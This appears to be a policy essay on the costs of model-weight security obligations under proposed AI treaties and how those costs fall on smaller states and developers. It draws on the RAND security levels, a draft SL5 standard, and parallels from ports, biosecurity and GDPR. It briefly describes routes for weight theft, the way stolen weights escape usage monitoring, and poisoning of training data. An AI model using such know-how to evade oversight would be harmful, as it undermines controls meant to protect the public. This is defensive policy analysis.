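# Who bears the cost of securing AI model weights: fairness to smaller states and developers

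## What weight security obligations are and whom they would bind

A weight security obligation is a legal or treaty duty to protect an AI model's weights from theft, to a stated level of security. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would impose this duty outright. Others depend on it because inspections to enforce limits on who may build the most capable models achieve little if a hostile state can steal a finished one.

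This kind of protection is expensive, and the parties likely to be obliged to provide it differ widely in what they can afford. A requirement that an established American company can meet may be too expensive for a two-year-old company, or for a small state that wants to run a model in a domestic data centre. The dispute is over who should pay and what happens to those who cannot.

The duty would apply only to some models, and proposals concentrate on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Covered weights are the weights of any model capable enough that a rule requires their protection.

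### Why weights, and why a theft is permanent

The US research organisation RAND (2024) singles out weights because they combine the results of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that go into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals finished weights avoids those costs. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and has to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy also runs without the monitoring and usage limits that a developer applies to its customers.

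*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a powerful model. It quotes RAND researchers as saying that theft gives use of the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, though not all. For example, a thief still needs chips to run the model.

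A developer cannot recall stolen weights or cancel them like a stolen password, because the thief can copy the file at will and run it on other machines. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Weights that a developer releases openly cannot be recalled either, so guarding any particular copy is pointless, which is why RAND leaves open models out of its analysis.

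### The RAND security levels

Any duty to protect weights has to specify how secure they must be and against which attackers. The usual terms for this come from RAND, whose researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop.

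| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
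| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, hardware built in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and RAND notes that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. RAND says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its own. State-proof security, meaning protection at or near SL5, is therefore a goal rather than a guarantee. In mid-2024, RAND thought that SL5 was currently impossible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

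The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A treaty clause that required only "SL5" would set an outcome without specifying what a party has to do to reach it.

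### Security clauses in proposed agreements

The most detailed draft treaty in this area says surprisingly little about weight theft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring. The first ten articles contain the limits on training, chips and research, and none of them obliges a state to protect weights from thieves. The nearest clauses restrain the inspectors and the treaty's own technical body:

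- Article IV.2(c): "Inspectors may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility."
- Article IV.2(f): the technical body "will maintain robust security practices".

Article IV.2(d) requires parties to give the technical body, on request, copies of models from monitored training runs, including the final version. The body would then hold weights itself and become an attractive target.

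The draft understandably gives little emphasis to theft, since a ban on training dangerous new models should leave few new weights worth stealing. But it lets people go on using existing models, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had already exceeded their training limit by mid-2025. They concede that nobody can stop people from using the models whose weights are public. A theft from a closed developer would add another model to that group.

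Poorer parties get few concessions. Every state has the same 120 days to find chip clusters of a size that cost about $500,000 or more in 2025 and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which the largest data centres go first, which would give small holders more time, but they worry that it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips. Members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay the coalition's regular budget. None of these articles provides for spending that money on a party's own guards or secure buildings.

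*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more direct duty. Governments would require companies to report the measures they take "to protect model weights from theft", with stricter and more codified rules as models grow more capable. An international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would later harmonise and monitor these domestic rules. To spare smaller parties, the rules would apply only to training runs above a set amount of computing power. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met SL3, and he expects companies to need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. A company above the compute threshold could not get this help if its state lacked strong security agencies.

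*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts duties by the risk of the AI system. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on "common safety standards". Developers could build and run very high-risk systems only "within an international joint AI lab", and extreme-risk systems would stay prohibited until sufficient safety measures exist. The outline leaves the weight protection required for a licence to be set in the standards. Cass-Beggs and colleagues are concerned about poorer countries, noting that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, against up to 91 percent in Europe. They propose wider access to AI and a share of its benefits, rather than help paying for security.

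An agreement may depend on weight security even if it has no explicit security clause. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states could check how a deployed model is being used by keeping its weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring that data centre closely. If a copy gets out, inspectors at the data centre can't see what the model is doing elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart list securing weights among the work that has to start early.

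### Four kinds of party

A state that develops frontier models has the widest range of things to protect. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and deployment on another organisation's premises. Such a state may have all five on its territory. The two leaders in frontier development, the United States and China, also have the intelligence services whose help SL5 probably requires.

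A state that only hosts models has data centres that run weights developed elsewhere. It need not secure a training run, but it still has to worry about buildings, staff and equipment suppliers, while much of the income from the model may go abroad. Some of the attacks on RAND's list, such as armed break-in and military takeover, are beyond what any company can handle, so stopping them depends on the host's police and army. A state could also hold covered weights well before it could defend them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre built in around 4 months, while RAND thinks some of the work behind SL5 may take years.

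States that only buy access to models over the internet have no weights to guard, but security obligations still affect them indirectly. RAND's measures for SL3 include limiting the number of queries from one account and blocking queries that look malicious, because an attacker can use ordinary access to imitate a model. These measures narrow the service customers receive, and the provider may pass on its security costs in the price. If one of these states later wanted to host or build models, it would face the full obligations from the start.

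A newer private developer faces the same measures as an incumbent (a developer already established at the frontier), but with less revenue and fewer security staff. At SL4 these measures include a team able to discover previously unknown software flaws, and vetting of investors, which is awkward for a company that depends on outside capital. Belfield would reply that hardly any such developers exist, but this seems too hasty. He expects frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any start-up or academic group could afford, so that compliance would be a small fraction of the total. However, Scher and colleagues place DeepSeek-V3 near the state of the art as of August 2025, and its training used only about a thirtieth of the computing power at which Belfield's threshold would begin. DeepSeek published its weights, so theft was not an issue, but another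 company working at that scale might want to keep its weights closed.

The number of these parties an agreement would bind depends on which states join. Scher and colleagues aim for nearly all states to join. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that some states with real but much weaker AI capability may stay out. A security duty that those states cannot meet would give them another reason to stay out.

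### The case for a uniform duty

A uniform obligation sets the same duty, at the same level and by the same date, for every state or developer. The main argument for it is that an attacker can take the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere. RAND makes this point about single organisations, and the same reasoning applies between organisations and between states.

Let p₁ to pₙ be each holder's yearly risk of losing its weights to a thief. If attacks on the holders are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

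P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In an invented example, five holders each have a 2% yearly risk of theft and a sixth has a 30% risk. The chance that all six keep their weights for a year is 0.98⁵ × 0.70, or about 63%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 37%. If the five careful holders became perfectly secure, the total would still be 30%. If the sixth reduced its risk to 2% instead, the total would fall to about 11%. Since a theft is permanent, the risk over several years matters more than the risk in one. Over five years at constant risk, 37% a year becomes about 90%, and 11% a year becomes about 45%.

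The result comes mostly from how much room the sixth holder has to improve. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.90 points, which is only fairly modestly more than the 0.65 points from the same cut at one of the other five. But the sixth holder's risk can fall by 28 points before it matches the others, while the other five can cut only ten points combined. Its improvements are probably also cheaper per point, given how costs rise towards SL5.

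This argument assumes that thefts from different holders are independent and that improving one holder's security doesn't change the risk to the others. Neither assumption is quite right. Holders often use the same software, so one flaw may expose several of them at once. That makes the chance of at least one theft lower than the formula gives, though it can't fall below the weakest holder's 30%. Attackers also choose their targets, so if the sixth holder improves, some of them will turn to the other five, and the true figure will be higher than 11%.

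The second assumption is that all weights are equally dangerous. This is fully true when six hosts keep copies of one model, because a thief needs only one copy. The assumption is much less reliable for six developers with six different models. Finke cites a gap of around 7 months between American and Chinese models, and a newer developer could be further behind. So the argument is stronger against a lax host of a frontier model than against a small company with a weaker model.

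Uniformity can also be defended on diplomatic grounds. In discussing inspections, Scher and colleagues warn that different procedures for different facilities could make an agreement less viable if parties see them as unfair. A single standard at least spares the parties from negotiating over who deserves leniency.

The calculation shows that the sixth holder's risk has to come down, but it doesn't settle who should pay, because the result is the same whoever provides the money. The sixth could also give up its weights altogether, at no cost to the other five. That would cut the yearly risk to just under 10%, slightly better than the 11% they would get by bringing the sixth up to their own standard. A uniform duty that the sixth could not afford would push it to give up its weights without anyone having to propose that. The holder whose improvement matters most may be the one least able to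 pay for it, and on security grounds alone the others have little reason to mind if it drops out.

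## What security against state attackers costs

RAND described SL5 mainly as a list of goals. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements that an architect or a security manager could start working from. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators take part in its technical work. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

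The standard is a draft, version 0.1, and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It contains no prices, but it is specific enough to show which costs are lower for smaller developers and which are the same for developers of any size.

### An attacker of fixed size

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public, and a state gives them infrastructure and access built up over decades. Several governments spend on this scale. RAND cites estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's cyber operations, and a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. RAND adds that a single attack costs these states far less than one would expect from these totals, because they reuse existing tools.

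A small developer could face the same state attackers as a large one. A company with annual revenue of $800 million could face an operation with a budget larger than that. A hostile state might well give a minor developer lower priority, but the standard has no lighter version for that case. It does let developers decide which of their models are capable enough to need SL5, so a company could avoid the expense by setting a high threshold. A treaty would presumably set the threshold for everyone.

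### What the standard requires

The whole development network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Sites can connect to each other, but every link needs two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The US government and its contractors can use stronger devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), while other buyers have to use commercial-grade ones.

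The encryption devices probably cost little compared with the sales a developer gives up. A model that exists only behind the air gap can't serve customers online. Thiergart and colleagues accept this loss because they expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from doing AI research inside the company. A company with other income can accept it more easily than a newer developer that depends on selling access. It is also unclear how far the problem can be solved. RAND called for more research on how to run commercial models at SL5. Thiergart (2025), speaking as co-lead of the task force in the talk *Security*, left open whether anyone could use a model at all under SL5 conditions.

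The air-gapped network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. These machines run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and researchers can't write code interactively there. Hardware at the boundary caps the rate at which data can leave. If the weights have size S and the cap is B, a thief who has beaten every other defence still needs time S/B to copy out all the weights. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take about 230 days, but the cap would still let through roughly 17,000 words of text every second.

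This works less well for small models. At the same cap, an attacker could copy out 200 gigabytes of weights in about 23 days, so the owner would need a cap one-tenth as high to get the same protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the method assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and developers need other controls where this isn't true.

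Large developers may be unable, as things stand, to train one model across several sites, because each enclave has to fit in one facility and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits of this kind were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

People can use the air-gapped network only from a "Red Zone", which follows parts of ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for highly classified intelligence. A Red Zone has unbroken, soundproofed walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks radio emissions that could reveal what the equipment is doing. People enter through two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is left out, or within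 15 if staff have locked it away. Racks that process covered weights need another 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

A company can pay a contractor to build all this but can't pay for a government inspector to approve the result, so the standard lets the company's own security chief certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and other parties to a treaty would have even more reason to doubt that it does.

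AI chips must keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, block the host computer from reading the chip's memory, and resist physical tampering. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the host's processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A manufacturer has to add such features before it sends the design to the factory, so developers need to request them years ahead. The standard assumes that manufacturers will consider these requests. They probably will for a company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips, but one that orders a few thousand will more likely have to take what the large customers asked for. One possible workaround is to run only software that the developer has verified can't leak data. This needs no help from the manufacturer but makes the developer's engineering harder.

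Money helps least with staff vetting. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Applicants complete a private version of the US government's clearance questionnaire, and the company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. A company of any size that needs people inside around the clock must cover 336 person-hours a week, which takes about ten people working 35 hours each, not counting holiday cover.

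These checks can use only the records that a private employer may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited against this attacker, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. In the United States, a company can't simply apply for clearances, because an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information, as RAND explains in separate work on personnel vetting. Thiergart and colleagues add that the US process is too slow for the AI industry and that many of the industry's technical staff are not citizens. A less-resourced state could pass a law giving its own developers access to police and intelligence files, but those files might not contain much.

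Finally, developers must check what they buy. They have to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and use methods such as X-rays to inspect important parts for tampering. Developers with government ties again have a better option, because the US Trusted Foundry programme for chips is closed to private companies unless they work for the government. The standard also treats training data as a supply, because an attacker could plant material in it that corrupts the model. Developers have to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing detector is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

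The table groups these costs by how they behave. The standard gives no prices, so the grouping is a judgement based on what each measure involves.

| Measure | Roughly the same for any developer | Grows with the operation | Can money alone buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Design and monitoring | Encryption devices per link, lost online sales | Mostly |
| Weight enclaves | Systems for testing and signing code | Hardware per enclave, researchers' time | Mostly, though training across sites may be impossible |
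| Secure buildings | Design, minimum guard force | Shielded rooms and racks | Yes for construction, no for government approval |
| Protected chips | Testing and integration | Price per chip | Only after a manufacturer decides to make them |
| Staff vetting | Vetting team, minimum number of top-level staff | Number of people to screen | No |
| Supply-chain checks | Supplier inventory and audits | Number of parts, volume of data | Partly |

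Part of the cost of every security measure is fixed. Buildings and chips are probably the largest expenses, but their cost grows with the size of the operation, so a small developer would pay less for them in total. The fixed part is harder to estimate because much of it pays for the time of specialists, who are scarce at any salary.

### Published estimates

The largest published figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal to the US government by Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's study of weight theft. Nevo wants the government to begin with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners. Nevo says these would need "tens of billions in funding" but gives no method or breakdown. The proposal doesn't separate the extra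 cost of security from the ordinary cost of a large data centre, or specify how many facilities would be built. The figure gives a sense of scale for a national programme but is little help in estimating what one developer would pay.

The other published figures are about time rather than money. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage discusses a hypothetical security measure that slows a company's research or product development by 50%, and adds that most measures have a much smaller effect. AI Lab Watch, a blog on the safety practices of AI companies, judges that reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It bases this on conversations with security specialists, not on a calculation. None of this gives a credible total cost for SL5, so treaty negotiators have no sound basis for assuming that the cost is known or affordable.

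### The same cost for two developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from a smaller developer. Suppose SL5 has a fixed cost of $400 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, and 50% for one with $800 million. The smaller developer's share would be 50 times larger whatever the fixed cost was.

Real costs are a mixture. If F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the part of the cost that grows in line with revenue, the total share is

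share = F/R + v.

With v at 2%, the large developer pays $1.2 billion, or 3% of its revenue, and the small one pays $416 million, or 52%. The small developer's share is now about 17 times the large one's, down from 50 times, but its burden is no lighter. It would need revenue of $8 billion for the fixed cost alone to fall to 5%, which would take a bit more than three years if its revenue doubled every year.

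Investors could cover the cost in the meantime, as they already cover the losses of many young companies, but the security they paid for would not directly earn anything. A public laboratory in a small state might have no revenue, so its government would have to weigh the $400 million against spending on hospitals and schools.

### Lost speed and long lead times

Brundage, a policy researcher, thinks that security is a burden mainly because it slows people down, and that direct spending is a lesser problem. Employees who can't use the weights find it harder to contribute, and when teams can't discuss their methods with each other, fewer people notice mistakes. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or not feasible. Thiergart warns that the strict separation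 of information used in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Moving engineers to remote data centres in the desert wouldn't work either, because hardly any of them want to live there.

How much speed a developer loses depends on what it has to protect. The SL5 Standard covers research and software as well as weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that protecting the methods behind a model from the most capable states could mean restricting travel, remote work and ordinary communication between researchers, because someone can give those methods away in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Brundage expects protecting most such secrets to be too burdensome and would concentrate on weights, which are too large for anyone to memorize. A treaty duty limited to weights would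 therefore burden developers much less than the full standard, though it would also leave more for spies to steal.

A slowdown can hurt a late entrant more than a leader even when it affects both equally. Suppose a newer developer is 6 months behind and improves its models 1.25 times as fast as the leader. It gains a quarter of a month every month and catches up in 24 months. If security slows both developers by 20%, the newer one's speed falls to 1.0 and the leader's to 0.8, and catching up takes 30 months. If the newer developer instead loses 30% while the leader still loses 20%, perhaps because its few engineers also have to build the security systems, its speed falls to 0.875 and catching up takes 80 months. By then it may well have run out of money. These numbers are invented, but the result holds more generally because the time needed to catch up depends on a small difference between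 two speeds.

Lead times also put newer developers at a disadvantage. The SL5 Task Force's promise of activation within six months applies only to developers that have already done the slow work on buildings, chips and staff. If getting ready takes three years, an incumbent that began in 2025 would be ready in 2028, and a company founded in 2027 would be ready in 2030. If an SL5 duty took effect in 2028, the younger company would have to keep its models below the threshold for two years, however much money it had.

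Incumbents also face a speed problem, because a company that tightens its security alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Requiring every company to tighten security would largely solve this, but late entrants would still have less time to prepare.

### What the leading developers say they can reach

The established companies have so far promised less than SL5, or promised it only in outline. AI Lab Watch reviewed three of their safety policies, as they stood before Anthropic's latest revision, and concluded that the companies planned for SL3 or SL4 at most, even for very powerful models.

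- Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that can do AI research almost without humans. Nevo notes that its plan for models that substantially help someone cause mass casualties was only SL2.
- OpenAI had a "High" security standard, which AI Lab Watch put at SL2 or slightly better, and said it would define a stricter "Critical" standard later. The High standard did not say which attackers it should stop.
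- Anthropic said it had put in place a standard, ASL-3, that protects against most attackers. This excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, and also some insiders. A future standard, ASL-4, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", but Anthropic had not yet specified it.

All three companies also allowed themselves an exception if competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. Anthropic widened its exception when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

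Policies describe what developers intend to do, and their actual security may be lower. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4. This informal estimate came from contact with the companies, which don't publish this information. AI Lab Watch argues that a company couldn't easily prove its security level to others even if it wanted to.

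Competition partly explains the modest ambition, but developers also cannot buy some of what SL5 requires. Nevo's list of tasks for the US government includes quarterly mock attacks by the NSA, the CIA and the military's cyber command, using secret software flaws and methods that no commercial tester has. It also includes sharing intelligence about planned thefts and releasing anti-tampering technology that the government has so far kept to itself. Thiergart says developers could reach SL4 without this kind of cooperation with the government, but not SL5. An American incumbent can at least ask its own government for this help, while developers in many other states would have to ask a foreign one.

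### Why the costs may fall

Brundage is more optimistic than most of the people he describes. He argues that security tools often get cheaper and easier to use as more people adopt them, and this argument deserves weight because it applies best to small developers. His example is single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services and is both safer and more convenient than what it replaced. He also points to the cryptographic keys that secure websites depend on. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. Model weights resemble these keys in one useful way, since almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to its weights.

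He proposes that governments and charities pay for open, well-documented designs that let staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. A newer developer could then start from a worked example for its own type of chip. Some of this shared work has begun. The SL5 Standard consists of additions to a widely used catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST released a concept paper for its own AI additions to the catalogue in August 2025, and asked for comments on an outline for predictive AI by February 2026.

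Protected chips could help in the same way. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data in a sealed part of the chip while the chip works on it, is valuable. In mid-2024 RAND thought this was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026, so progress has been slower than a treaty with a near deadline would need. Once the chips exist, though, any developer that can buy them benefits from design work that larger customers paid for.

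Shared designs reduce the costs that don't depend on a developer's size. If they cut the hypothetical $400 million to $100 million, the small developer would pay 12.5% of its revenue instead of 50%, and might survive. The large developer would pay 0.25%, so the small one would still pay a share of revenue 50 times larger.

The lower levels are already a much smaller problem. According to RAND, organisations get many of the SL1 protections by using modern cloud services, and SL2 consists mostly of current industry practice applied without gaps. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* provides a common set of controls that suits both image classifiers and text generators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly describe the lowest two levels for protecting methods as an extension of what companies already do. A newer developer that can't reach SL2 probably shouldn't be handling covered weights,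 and a treaty that required only SL2 would exclude few serious companies.

The optimistic case is weaker for SL5. Better software doesn't make a shielded building much cheaper or give an employer access to police files. An ordinary cloud service can't do the job either, since customers reach it through the internet and the SL5 network allows no outside connection. AI Lab Watch expects AI to do much of the security work before SL5 becomes necessary, and suggests that companies work now on whatever AI won't speed up. That probably includes construction and recruiting trusted staff, which companies founded later can't start now.

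## Whether security rules protect established developers

A common complaint about AI regulation is that strict rules suit the companies already at the top. Applied to model weights, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Protecting weights from capable attackers has large costs that don't shrink with the size of the developer.
2. These costs weigh more on newer developers than on incumbents.
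3. Incumbents help write the rules.
4. So the rules reduce competition by more than safety requires.

Even if a security rule is expensive, hardest on small companies and drafted by large ones, it could still be no stricter than the danger justifies.

People who argue that security rules protect established developers often conflate three claims: that the rules raise the cost of entry, that incumbents seek them for that reason, and that the lost competition outweighs the security gained. Each could be true without the others. For example, a rule that nobody meant as a barrier may still do more harm than good, and incumbents may push for a worthwhile rule for selfish reasons. Motives still matter somewhat, because regulators rely on incumbents to tell them what security costs and which measures are necessary.

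### Whether smaller parties pay more

The best figures on how security costs vary with size come from ports. In July 2004 the ISPS Code, a set of international security rules, became binding on ports that serve foreign shipping. Each port facility had to assess its weak points, write a security plan, appoint a security officer and hold regular drills. For *Maritime Security* (2007), UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, collected questionnaires from 55 ports in 28 countries about what they spent from 2003 to 2005 and compared the larger half of the ports with the smaller half.

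| Average annual cost | Larger ports | Smaller ports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a share of revenue | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Per tonne of cargo | $0.03 | $0.06 | 2.0 |
| Per standard container | $1.60 | $2.50 | 1.6 |
| Per port facility | $81,000 | $128,000 | 1.6 |
| Per ship call | $132 | $244 | 1.8 |

UNCTAD also gives figures for two European ports, which are enough for a rough estimate of the fixed cost. One handled 1.4 million tonnes a year and spent $296,000 on security, while the other handled 152 million tonnes and spent $19 million. If the cost is a fixed sum F plus a rate v per million tonnes, then

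F + 1.4v = 296,000

F + 152v = 19,000,000

which gives v ≈ $124,000 and F ≈ $122,000. The fixed sum makes up 41% of the small port's bill and less than 1% of the large port's. Two ports can't establish a general rule, but they show that even a modest fixed cost can produce this pattern.

UNCTAD suggests a second cause, that large ports had probably already bought fences and cameras to stop theft. Established AI developers have a similar head start if they have already paid for the lower security levels.

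The survey has clear weaknesses. UNCTAD sent the questionnaire through industry associations and doesn't know how many ports received it. Most replies came from developed regions, and ports that had closed couldn't reply. Still, 93% of the respondents reported full compliance, so most of them could evidently bear the extra cost.

The direction of this result probably applies to model weights, but its size does not. A port that spends 3% of its revenue on security can add a charge for its users, many of whom have no other port nearby. The hypothetical small developer whose SL5 costs are 52% of revenue can't do this, because its customers can switch to a rival within days. The Code also didn't require ports to withstand a foreign intelligence service's top-priority operations.

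Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens are a closer parallel for staff vetting and guarded buildings. US laws passed in 2001 and 2002 restricted who could work with "select agents" (pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons) and added many procedures for handling them. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in the following year.

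*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium, as a control. According to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, but didn't change for the control. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes scientists on the reasons. Some told the research team that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money went to guards, cameras and walls. A virologist at a US Army laboratory said that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter its most secure area. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months before they could start training to work there.

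These numbers probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding rose steeply in the same years, and such increases also pay for new buildings and for vaccine work that yields few papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't correct for this, since funding for *Klebsiella* research presumably didn't surge. The per-dollar figures also don't compare small laboratories with large ones, so they support the first premise (security is expensive) much better than the second. The delay in clearing staff does apply well to AI developers, though, since waiting for three new engineers affects a developer with 30 engineers more than one with 3,000.

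The evidence on defence contractors is less precise but involves private companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, reviewed seven US regimes that impose security standards on private organisations, from nuclear plants to hospitals. It found that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees regard the rules on classified information and on contractors' cybersecurity as a significant barrier to defence work. Small companies often have no security team, and the costs continue after the first year because systems need upgrades, staff need training and assessors return.

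The newest of these programmes is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, filed a letter of concerns about the proposed rule (*DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule*, 2024). The Department of Defense made some concessions. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published* presents a cut from five assessment levels to three as a way to simplify the process for small and medium-sized businesses. The department is also phasing the programme in over three years, partly to limit the financial impact on small companies (Friedman, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*, 2025).

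CMMC is a useful guide to the lower security levels but a poor one to SL5. It also differs from a treaty duty, because a contractor that finds the rules too expensive can stop bidding and sell to civilian customers, while a developer bound by a treaty would have no market where the rules didn't apply.

### Whether higher costs leave fewer competitors

Unequal costs reduce competition only if some companies leave or never enter. Here the evidence is more mixed than the entrenchment argument suggests.

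After 2002, more organisations took part in pathogen research and they collaborated more, although Dias and colleagues had expected the work to gather around a few gatekeeper institutions. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in the part of anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. The one sign of strain among researchers was faster turnover of authors, which the control field didn't show. The likely explanation is that government funding grew enough for laboratories to absorb a large fall in efficiency. An expensive rule need not drive researchers out of a field if somebody pays for it, but a newer AI developer can't count on a similar rise in public funding.

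Data protection law is the clearest case of rules concentrating a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the EU began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018. One week after enforcement began, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the top vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Facebook and Google gained relative to their rivals.

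Both companies still lost business. In AdExchanger's *Privacy regs like GDPR hurt competition in the short term, study finds*, Johnson says he wouldn't describe them as "wearing party hats". A company can lose customers and still gain market share if its rivals lose a larger fraction of theirs. Suppose the top vendor has 60 customers and its rivals have 40. If the top vendor loses 5 and the rivals lose 10, the market shrinks by 15%, and the top vendor's share rises from 60% to about 65%.

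The cause may also have been different from the one in the entrenchment argument. The study recorded which vendors websites chose, but did not measure what compliance cost each vendor. Websites may have dropped small vendors because they trusted large ones to follow the law. The same could easily happen in AI. A bank might choose a well-known, certified provider over a two-year-old company even if the newer company's security is just as good.

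Johnson and colleagues found that the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Weight security under a treaty would involve close inspection of a few companies, so the advertising market is probably the better comparison. A small advertising vendor could adjust its product within months and win customers back, whereas some SL5 measures take years to prepare.

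Mitch and colleagues report that the security rules for defence work deter some small companies from seeking or keeping it. They don't estimate how many, or how much the Pentagon loses as a result.

### What incumbents want from the rules

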